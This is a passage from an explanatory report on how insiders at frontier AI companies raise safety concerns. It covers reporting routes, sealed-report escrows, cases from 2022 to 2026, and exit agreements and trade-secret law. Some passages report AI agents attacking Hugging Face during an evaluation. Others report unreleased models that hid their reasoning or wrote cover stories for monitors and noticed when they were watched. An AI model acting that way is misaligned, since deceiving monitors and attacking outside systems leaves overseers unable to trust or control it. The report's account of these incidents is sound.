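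Going to the press carries more legal risk than any other route except an open statement. OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, and mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix on EU law, for limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public. Ganz and Koch call legal protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US". When this route fails, it is typically because the reporter cannot confirm the story in time. A biologist who brings one document about a test that few people understand might wait weeks while a newspaper looks for a second source.

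The same information can take several routes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes how the letter to the SEC reached the Washington Post, which reported it in mid-July 2024. Grassley's letter followed less than three weeks later. A regulator might have taken months to comment publicly, and its procedures would have kept the matter quiet in the meantime.

Finally, the biologist could post what she knows under her own name. Anyone could read it, including her company's rivals and people interested in the weakness she describes, but readers could not check her claim. A company can also answer in general terms, as OpenAI did when current and former employees published their "right to warn" letter in June 2024. It replied that it was proud of its safety record, and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that it also noted it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee.

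### Organisations that help

A few non-profits help people to choose among these routes. None of them can make a company do anything.

AIWI, founded in 2024, connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers legal defence grants and digital privacy advice. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The biologist might ask whether extra training in laboratory science could plausibly change the result of a weapons test. She might save herself a good deal of trouble if the expert said no, and would have a stronger case if he said yes, though he would be judging a description of the model rather than the model itself.

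Psst.org is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. Its co-founder, the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, helped write the report by Wilson and colleagues and was one of the experts who reviewed AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's earlier policy.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, gives the most cautious advice. AIWI quotes its recommendation that insiders generally avoid internal channels, especially where the company's lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must serve the company and need not tell the government. AIWI itself recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. It cites research in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers try their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of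 the cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting elsewhere.

Advice that is good for the employee may be bad for everyone else. The people who could most easily repeat the biologist's test within two weeks all work at her company. If she avoids them and spends ten days finding a lawyer, she is safer, but the company may release the model untested. When the danger is close, a quick consultation with a lawyer followed by an internal report seems a better compromise, with the attorney general as the next step.

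### Sealed reports

Part of the biologist's risk comes from being first. If five people know about the skipped test, each may be willing to support a colleague's complaint but not to make one alone, so nobody speaks up. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem at Boeing, where whistleblowers had each seen hazards but did not know about one another, so they could not present the whole story and the company could dismiss them one at a time.

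In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a remedy, with sexual harassment as a leading example. A person gives a sealed report to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if a condition is met. The usual condition is that a second person reports the same matter. For the biologist it would work like this:

1. She writes down what she knows, addresses it to the attorney general, and deposits it with the intermediary. The company learns nothing.
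2. A few days later a colleague who is drafting the model's public safety report notices that the test results come from an old version. He deposits a report too.
3. The intermediary sees that both reports concern the same model and the same test, and sends them on together.

The attorney general now has two independent accounts, which would make it harder for the company to portray either person as a lone disgruntled employee. If the colleague had never come forward, the biologist's report would have stayed sealed and her position at work would not have changed.

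The chance of a match depends on how many people know about the problem. Suppose that *n* other employees have seen it and that each independently has a probability *q* of depositing a report. Once the biologist has deposited hers, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 20%, that chance is about 67% when five others know and 20% when only one does. An escrow is therefore weakest for the most compartmentalised projects. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, since one frightening dismissal could discourage all of them from reporting.

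Delay is a worse problem for catastrophic risks than for harassment. A warning that is still unmatched when the model is released has failed, and its author may have kept quiet elsewhere because she thought she had done her part. She could reduce this danger by having the intermediary ask her, two days before the release, whether to send the report anyway. Matching can also fail if one person writes about a biology test and another about a misleading safety report, and the intermediary doesn't recognise that they concern the same matter. Recognising this may require reading both reports. The company could also deposit a false report to find out whether a real one exists, so the intermediary would have to verify depositors' identities.

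The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what an escrow could add. Some OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in May, and others came across it on 27 June. If one person from each group had deposited a report, the escrow would have matched them two weeks before the attack. But people in both groups would have had to be worried enough to deposit one, and the staff on call in June advised that the evaluation could continue.

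### The routes side by side

| Route | Who receives the report | What the recipient can compel | Protection of identity | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or safety team | Colleagues who know the work | Whatever lies within their authority, such as repeating a test | None | They understand the concern but put the schedule first |
| Anonymous internal channel | Usually a compliance team or a designated officer | An internal inquiry, but seldom a delay | Good technically, weak if few people know the facts | The team finds that the right people have already decided |
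| Board or safety committee | Directors | A delay, a new test or a change of chief executive | Little for a direct approach, more through a hotline | The report never arrives, or directors rely on management's account |
| Regulator or attorney general | Government lawyers and officials | Documents, fines and, through a court, changes in conduct | Often confidential, but it varies by agency | Too slow, or too little technical expertise |
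| Legislator | A member of Congress and staff | Nothing alone; a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses | Depends on the office's discretion | The company gives an incomplete answer |
| Journalist | A reporter and editors, then readers | Nothing | A promise of confidentiality, which the company may defeat by checking its records | Nobody can confirm the story in time |
| Public statement | Everyone, including rivals | Nothing | Usually none | Readers cannot check it, and the company replies in general terms |

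## What have insiders revealed, and what did it change?

Since 2024, insiders have used most of these routes to speak about frontier AI companies. Some disclosed a specific fact unknown to outsiders, such as that a company had skipped a safety review. Others said only that the technology frightened them or that they no longer trusted their employer. Newspapers often call both groups whistleblowers, although disclosing a fact and expressing alarm serve different purposes.

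When an insider discloses a specific fact, others can check it. A director who hears about a skipped review can ask for the minutes, and the company then has to confirm or deny the claim. An expression of alarm may persuade outsiders to ask questions, but it doesn't tell them which ones. How seriously they should take it depends largely on what the speaker could have seen and what he gave up by speaking. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up equity in the company so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024). This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

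### The Bing test in India

The best-corroborated disclosure is about a review that did not happen. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release.

In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge or the safety board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test.

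OpenAI's board found out about the test by accident, when Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it at the meeting. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leaders at the time, so Altman may have said nothing because he did not know.

Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had publicly reported the chatbot's strange behaviour on 23 November 2022, months before it became notorious in the United States for telling a journalist that it loved him. But as an outsider, he could not have known which model he was talking to, or that a safety board existed and had not been consulted.

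Microsoft's account of the tests changed several times. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Later that year Microsoft told the British government, in a statement on its safety practices, that it had put several frontier models through the joint review, including GPT-4. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the statement as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* and dates it to 26 October. The claim may be literally true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release, but the statement did not disclose that the test had come first.

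When The New York Times asked about the claim, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests in India had involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after The New Yorker's article, but this is the only source for that timing and it is second-hand, so the confirmation may have come earlier.

Other evidence supports the confirmation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists the unapproved test among the things Altman did not tell the board. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also described the test when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to CryptoRank, she said that the model itself posed no major risk, but that what mattered was having safety processes that people reliably follow. She seems right on both points, because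 the test in India did not risk a catastrophe, but Microsoft could have bypassed the same board with a more dangerous model.

The disclosure had one large but temporary consequence. CryptoRank describes the test as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Another was that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. About 95% of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he soon returned. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the missing review itself had been "kind of completely ignored".

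### The right to warn

Earlier, in June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for better ways to raise such matters. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

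The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and have financial reasons not to. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the employer. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

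1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that a person has already earned.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns about risk with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
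4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most controversial, because it would sometimes allow an employee to publish the company's secrets. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try that first. A company could therefore have greatly reduced the risk of leaks by granting the second principle, which called for such a process.

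The safety committee OpenAI mentioned in its reply included Altman, as The Decoder pointed out. The committee was therefore a poor answer to people who wanted a way to raise concerns without going through management.

It is hard to credit the letter with much of what OpenAI has done since. The company's hotline was already two months old when the letter appeared, and Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* noted OpenAI's statement that it had already reversed its policy on exit agreements. OpenAI still falls well short of the letter's other principles, since its hotline does not guarantee a route to the board and its policy forbids leaks to the media.

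The letter did influence some politicians. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman and cited The New York Times's coverage of the insiders' warning. But the signatories had not described any incident, so a politician who wanted to investigate would have had to find a starting point elsewhere.

### Rushed tests and stealable models

The following month, the Sun Journal reported that testers at OpenAI had compressed their evaluations of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, into a single week, despite complaints from employees. This was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

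The same article fairly called the signatories' letter "cryptic". The account of the testing was much easier to use because it specified a week, which can be checked against the company's records of when its tests began and ended. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI for details of its safety practices and employee agreements by 13 August.

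The story does not show that GPT-4o was dangerous, and many of the employees who complained had expected it to pass. They objected that their managers were treating the framework as an afterthought. As with the test in India, they worried about what would happen when the company applied the same habits to a more capable model.

William Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, made the most serious factual claim of 2024. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, partly on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Toner and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, among the other witnesses. According to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), security flaws would, for long periods, have let him or hundreds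 of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Saunders's testimony about security flaws at OpenAI bears directly on catastrophic risk and is specific enough to investigate. He did not give dates or explain how the flaws worked, which was sensible if any of them remained, but the senators could have asked OpenAI privately for its security records. He also had good reason to be careful, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

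The 2026 reports about employees' wide access to OpenAI's code partly support him by making it more credible that security was generally loose. They don't confirm that engineers could have taken GPT-4, because OpenAI says it keeps model weights elsewhere.

Some of Saunders's other claims deserve more trust than others. He said that the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said much the same when he left in May 2024. According to Transformer, Leike complained of a shortage of computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total. Saunders and Leike are not fully independent witnesses because they worked on the same team, but OpenAI's records of who used its chips could show how much computing power the team received.

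Saunders also warned that OpenAI's latest model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left the company seven months before it announced o1, so he was probably relying on public information. He also thought it plausible that within three years someone could build a system able to do most human jobs, a forecast that an outsider could have made too.

He asked the senators for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection, and mandatory third-party testing. His testimony is hard to link to any particular change in OpenAI's security. The company moved engineers to security work almost two years later, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

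### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026, two more researchers resigned within days of each other, Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described that week's departures as those of people responsible for building safety guardrails. This description fits Sharma, who led a safeguards team, better than Hitzig, whose main public complaint was about advertising in ChatGPT. Sharma wrote in general terms about a world in peril from several crises at once. The two resignations gave outsiders almost no information about catastrophic risk that they could check.

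Resignations like these can still be evidence, but people easily overestimate its strength. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and one in a thousand would resign in alarm each year even if the company were very careful. We should expect about three alarmed resignations a year, so one or two are very weak evidence. Ten would be stronger evidence, especially if they came from the small group working on dangerous capabilities. Transformer's count of eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024 was more informative for this reason, although some had not chosen to leave.

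Ten resignations are also less informative if one of them caused the others. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his departure on social media and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers soon followed his example by speaking publicly, though they kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

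Coxon did not claim to have found a hidden danger at Anthropic. In an interview he said that public incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fear, and that his decision had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing". But outsiders who had taken him for an eccentric learned from the reaction to his post that many of his colleagues privately agreed with him. A New York Times article quotes an employee who wrote in an internal group chat that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying".

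Some of those colleagues then asked executives to pause development, and the executives responded unusually quickly. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match this.

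Coxon may have hastened these promises, but he was probably not their main cause. Researchers at several companies had been discussing a slowdown since July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei had called for regulation the year before. If Coxon had stayed, Amodei might well have published a similar essay later in the autumn.

The promises also have limits. The companies feared that an agreement to pause could break competition law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reports that the companies kept developing more powerful systems after the essay, though they restricted access to some models. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax".

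### Acting together

An employee who resigns loses whatever influence they had inside the company. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, made this point two days after Coxon's announcement, when she introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people considering leaving to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition wants to strengthen safeguards and help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments.

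The letter that restored Altman in 2023 showed that staff have leverage, because OpenAI could not have carried on as before if almost all its employees had left. But that letter had a single demand, which nearly everyone supported. Employees who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree about whether to pause training, delay a release or spend more on security, so a coalition may have trouble choosing a demand that enough of them would risk their jobs for.

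Collective letters face a similar difficulty. "Pacing the Frontier" was one of those that circulated in 2026, and by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of how many they had signed. Many signatures make a concern harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. But the drafters have to leave out anything that only a few signatories know or that might breach a contract, so a letter that hundreds of people can sign will rarely contain a new fact.

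A public hearing can do better, because members can ask a witness what she saw. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from people at AI companies and recently departed employees, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A city council has little power over a frontier AI company, but its hearings leave a public record that state or federal investigators can use.

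### Fears about unreleased models

The broadest expression of alarm so far came on November 24, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

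Mills's sources also said that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Researchers often monitor a model by having it write out its reasoning before it acts, so that people or software can look for signs of cheating. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. If this is true, a company could get good results from its usual safety tests and be badly misled.

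These claims are more useful than a general warning, but they would be more useful still if the published account identified the models and tests and included how often the deception occurred. A model that hides its reasoning once in ten thousand runs is a very different problem from one that does so once in ten. Readers cannot measure this rate, but an external evaluator with access to the models could, and now has a reason to ask about it.

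Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same debate, so their accounts are good evidence that it took place. They are weaker evidence of how the models behaved, since several sources may have heard about the same test from the same colleague. They also do not show what most employees think, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who said that attitudes among people he knew at the companies had begun to change in June, but those people may not be representative either.

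Some of the account fits what was already public. Unreleased models had been involved in the Hugging Face attack, and in September the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had said models were getting better at recognising when people were watching them. The companies did not dispute the general picture. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

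Some people at the companies favour keeping the best models in-house and selling only products built with them. This would stop the public from misusing a model directly. The main weakness, which Anthropic's remark identifies, is that only staff and any invited evaluators would see how the model behaved.

Within days, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. By early December, neither remark had visibly led to a new rule.

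### How often anyone changed course

| Case | Route | What insiders disclosed | Corroboration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India (2022) | Informal word to a director, then the press, a book and a court | Fact: Microsoft bypassed the safety board | Strong: Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 | Contributed to Altman's brief dismissal |
| "Right to Warn" letter (June 2024) | Public statement | Mainly a request for freedom to disclose | No specific incident to check | Members of Congress cited the warning |
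| GPT-4o testing (July 2024) | Press | Fact: one week of safety tests | Employees' accounts; OpenAI denied cutting corners | Five senators sent questions |
| Saunders's testimony (September 2024) | Legislature | Fact: engineers could have stolen GPT-4; also forecasts | Partial | No change clearly due to it |
| Sharma and Hitzig (February 2026) | Public resignations | Alarm and objections to company policy | Little to check on catastrophic risk | No change clearly due to them |
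| Coxon (September 2026) | Public resignation | Alarm | Colleagues said they shared it | Executives promised a slower pace, perhaps partly because of him |
| Staff coalition, letters and New York hearing (autumn 2026) | Collective and public statements | Mainly demands and alarm | Varies by speaker | No change clearly due to them |
| Axios report (November 2026) | Press | Alarm, with some facts about unnamed models | Partial | Calls for action in Congress |

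In one of these eight cases, the Bing test, an insider's information demonstrably helped change what a company did, but the company reversed the change within days. Coxon's resignation may be a second. Governments asked questions and held hearings, but there is no clear evidence that an insider's disclosure led a government to adopt a rule or stop a release in any of the eight cases.

Two changes not listed in the table were clearer. OpenAI abandoned its restrictive exit agreements after former employees disclosed them, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. In each case, decision-makers had something specific to examine, either the wording of a contract or the behaviour of a particular model. Specific information is not always enough, however. OpenAI's executives received a fairly clear warning about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack and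 went ahead with the tests.

The count probably understates what insiders achieve. If a manager repeats a test because a colleague complained, nobody outside the company is likely to hear about it, whereas a complaint that managers ignore may end up in a newspaper. Public alarm can also take years to affect the law, and by then it is hard to say whose warning led to the change.

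## What do employment contracts and trade-secret law forbid?

The "Right to Warn" signatories made no shocking revelations in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press at the time concerned the Bing test. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to a possible reason in the letter, where the signatories wrote that agreements with their employers prevented them from saying more.

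Employees at technology companies usually sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join, and it continues to bind them after they leave. Such agreements can cover almost everything an employee learns. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff defined proprietary information to include policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", as well as programs and data. Former employees could disclose this information only with written consent from the chief operating officer. A definition this broad covers the fact that a team skipped a safety test as well as the model's design.

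Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has not signed an agreement. As LawAI explains, a trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. A person who wrongfully discloses one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. A new training method clearly qualifies as a trade secret. The fact that a manager skipped a test may not. But the documents that prove it probably describe what the model can do, so an employee who hands them over may be disclosing trade secrets.

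### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause barred "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements made in a way likely to harm its reputation, even if they only repeated criticism already published in a newspaper. It made no exception for true statements and had no end date. Another clause forbade interfering with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers or investors, so a former engineer who warned an investor about poor security might have broken both clauses.

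Former employees also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyers, accountants, tax advisers and immediate family. An employee was liable if her husband told a friend. According to Willison (2024), who quoted the first press report on the agreement, even acknowledging that it existed was a violation.

OpenAI secured these promises with company shares, which often made up most of an employee's pay. Shares "vest" over time, and employees generally assume they can keep vested shares permanently. But OpenAI told departing employees in a letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep theirs. It offered nothing else in return. The papers employees signed on joining had mentioned a "general release", but that phrase normally means a waiver of legal claims, and few employees gave it much thought.

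A former employee who signed and later broke the agreement could lose the equity and owe damages and legal fees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* notes that a critical blog post could in principle have cost its author more than everything they owned. OpenAI would first have had to prove a breach, normally in private arbitration, but few people would want to take that risk.

OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional chances for holders of a private company's shares to sell them for cash. He would keep his equity but might be unable to sell it for years.

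### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Most former employees gave in and signed. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI but did not yet know what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision that threatened to. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

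On 22 May Vox published documents that made this hard to believe. Kwon had signed the departure letter that made an employee's vested equity conditional on signing. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held the equity. These let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Gizmodo took this as a sign that Altman had known. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but ignorance would not excuse him, because the clauses threatened his employees' savings.

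OpenAI then backed down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company wrote to former employees promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. The wording of this promise covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from the exit papers and released most former staff from it, but not those whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

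The retreat only partly removed the threat of exclusion from tender offers. Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used, or planned to use, this threat against former employees. The company said only that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. It did not say whether this applied regardless of what they said about the company. Piper argued that OpenAI should commit to excluding nobody for criticising it or refusing to sign. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so any other company could propose the same terms.

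### What unsold equity does to a decision

Equity can discourage people from speaking even if a company never takes any away. In an invented example, an engineer has $1.7 million in vested equity that she cannot sell until the next tender offer. She thinks she would have a 10% chance of losing it if she criticised the company publicly, so her expected loss from speaking is $170,000.

Most people would give up more than that to avoid the risk, because losing 85% of one's wealth is so much worse than losing a little. Economists often represent this by measuring well-being as the logarithm of wealth, which makes every halving of wealth equally bad. The certain loss *L* that she would find as bad as the gamble is then given by

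ln(2,000,000 − *L*) = 0.9 ln(2,000,000) + 0.1 ln(300,000)

This makes *L* about $346,000, roughly twice the expected loss.

If she waits for the tender offer and sells half her equity, *L* falls to about $108,000, ignoring tax. Equity can therefore delay a warning as well as prevent it, and a few months' delay is enough to make a warning about an imminent release useless. If she believes a promise like OpenAI's and puts the risk at 1%, *L* is about $38,000 even without a sale. This is still a lot to pay for a warning that may change nothing, and it leaves out legal fees and the effect on her career.

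### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some contracts require an employee to tell the company, or get its permission, before speaking to officials. She then cannot report anonymously, and the employer has time to object or look for other grounds to dismiss her.

In July 2024 the law firm representing anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers issued a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), about their complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The complaint relied mainly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a person is one way to break the rule. The whistleblowers' letter to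 the SEC made four allegations about OpenAI's contracts:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements contained violations.
4. Employees had to give up the rewards that the government offers to whistleblowers.

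The fourth allegation matters because whistleblower awards can be large. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded over $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. An award of that size could more than make up for the equity the engineer in the example lost. Senator Grassley, whose office shared the letter with reporters, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's policies seemed to discourage people from speaking up and from being paid for it.

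OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement gives the allegations mixed support. One paragraph says that nothing in the agreement prevents a person from giving information to a state or federal agency, which counts against the first two allegations. But the ban on disclosing proprietary information comes seven paragraphs later and does not repeat this exception, so an employee with a week to sign might well have missed it. The agreement did require employees to keep its terms secret. It also required them to give up money from certain claims that agencies might pursue on their behalf, though it is debatable whether this covered SEC rewards. The complaint also covered other contracts, including ones for current employees, so the exit agreement alone cannot settle whether the allegations are true.

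OpenAI's reversal in May might not have protected it from an SEC penalty. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its contracts and contact the signatories. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements it had asked clients to sign. Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether it had granted it. The answer would have shown how far OpenAI applied the consent rule in practice.

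Rule 21F-17 is of limited use against catastrophic risk because it protects only reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. A report that a company skipped a weapons test would qualify if the company had told investors it ran the test. If the company had told them nothing, the employee would struggle to show that the rule covered her report.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

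Whistleblower Network News reports that the whistleblowers' lawyers thought the contracts might also violate the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Since 2016 this federal law has given people immunity, under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, when they disclose trade secrets in certain ways. A person has to meet four conditions:

- **Confidence.** She must make the disclosure in confidence.
- **Recipient.** She must make it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
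- **Purpose.** Her sole purpose must be to report or investigate something.
- **Subject.** That something must be a suspected violation of law. She does not have to prove that a violation occurred.

If she meets all four, neither the company nor a prosecutor can hold her liable under trade-secret law. But as written, the immunity does not cover breach-of-contract claims or stop the company from firing her.

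The conditions leave a large gap for people who want to report a danger. The biologist who finds that nobody repeated a weapons test after her company retrained its model might share the documents in several ways:

| What she does with the documents | Is she immune? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends them in confidence to California's attorney general, because the company's published policy required the test | Yes | She suspects a violation of state law |
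| Sends them to the same office, although neither the policy nor any law required the test | Probably not | The model may be dangerous, but she suspects no violation |
| Shows them to a lawyer to find out whether the company broke the law | Yes, if that is her only purpose | The immunity covers disclosures to lawyers |
| Asks an independent biologist for a second opinion | No | The biologist is neither an official nor a lawyer |
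| Gives them to a journalist | No | The immunity does not cover the press |

The second row matters most for catastrophic risk. The employee's evidence and the danger to the public are the same as in the first row, but she may lose the immunity because her company promised less. A company with a vague safety policy therefore exposes its employees to more legal risk when they report a danger.

### The case for secrecy

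AI companies have good reasons to guard their secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could steal a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to spend money on research, including safety research.

The public also has an interest in secrecy. A foreign government could strip stolen weights of their safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen could help someone make it. An employee who publishes such an account may not know which detail is dangerous. Courts can punish her afterwards, but they cannot recover a file that thousands of people have copied, so a company has to deter the disclosure in advance. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 suggests that theft is also a realistic worry, though prosecutors have yet to prove their case.

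Secrecy can also help safety work. Researchers who expect their messages to reach a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts, and managers would then hear fewer of them. OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in a note saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

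These are strong arguments for protecting weights, research methods and the details of dangerous capabilities. They do little to justify a ban on criticism, which mainly protects a company's reputation, and they don't justify hiding the exit agreement itself. They also don't rule out confidential reports to officials, although any government office storing them would need good security because spies would have reason to break into it.

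### What the contracts say now

OpenAI says it has removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and its current policy lets staff go to a government agency without telling the company first. But it still enforces its rules on confidential information. It says the three researchers broke those rules, though they dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

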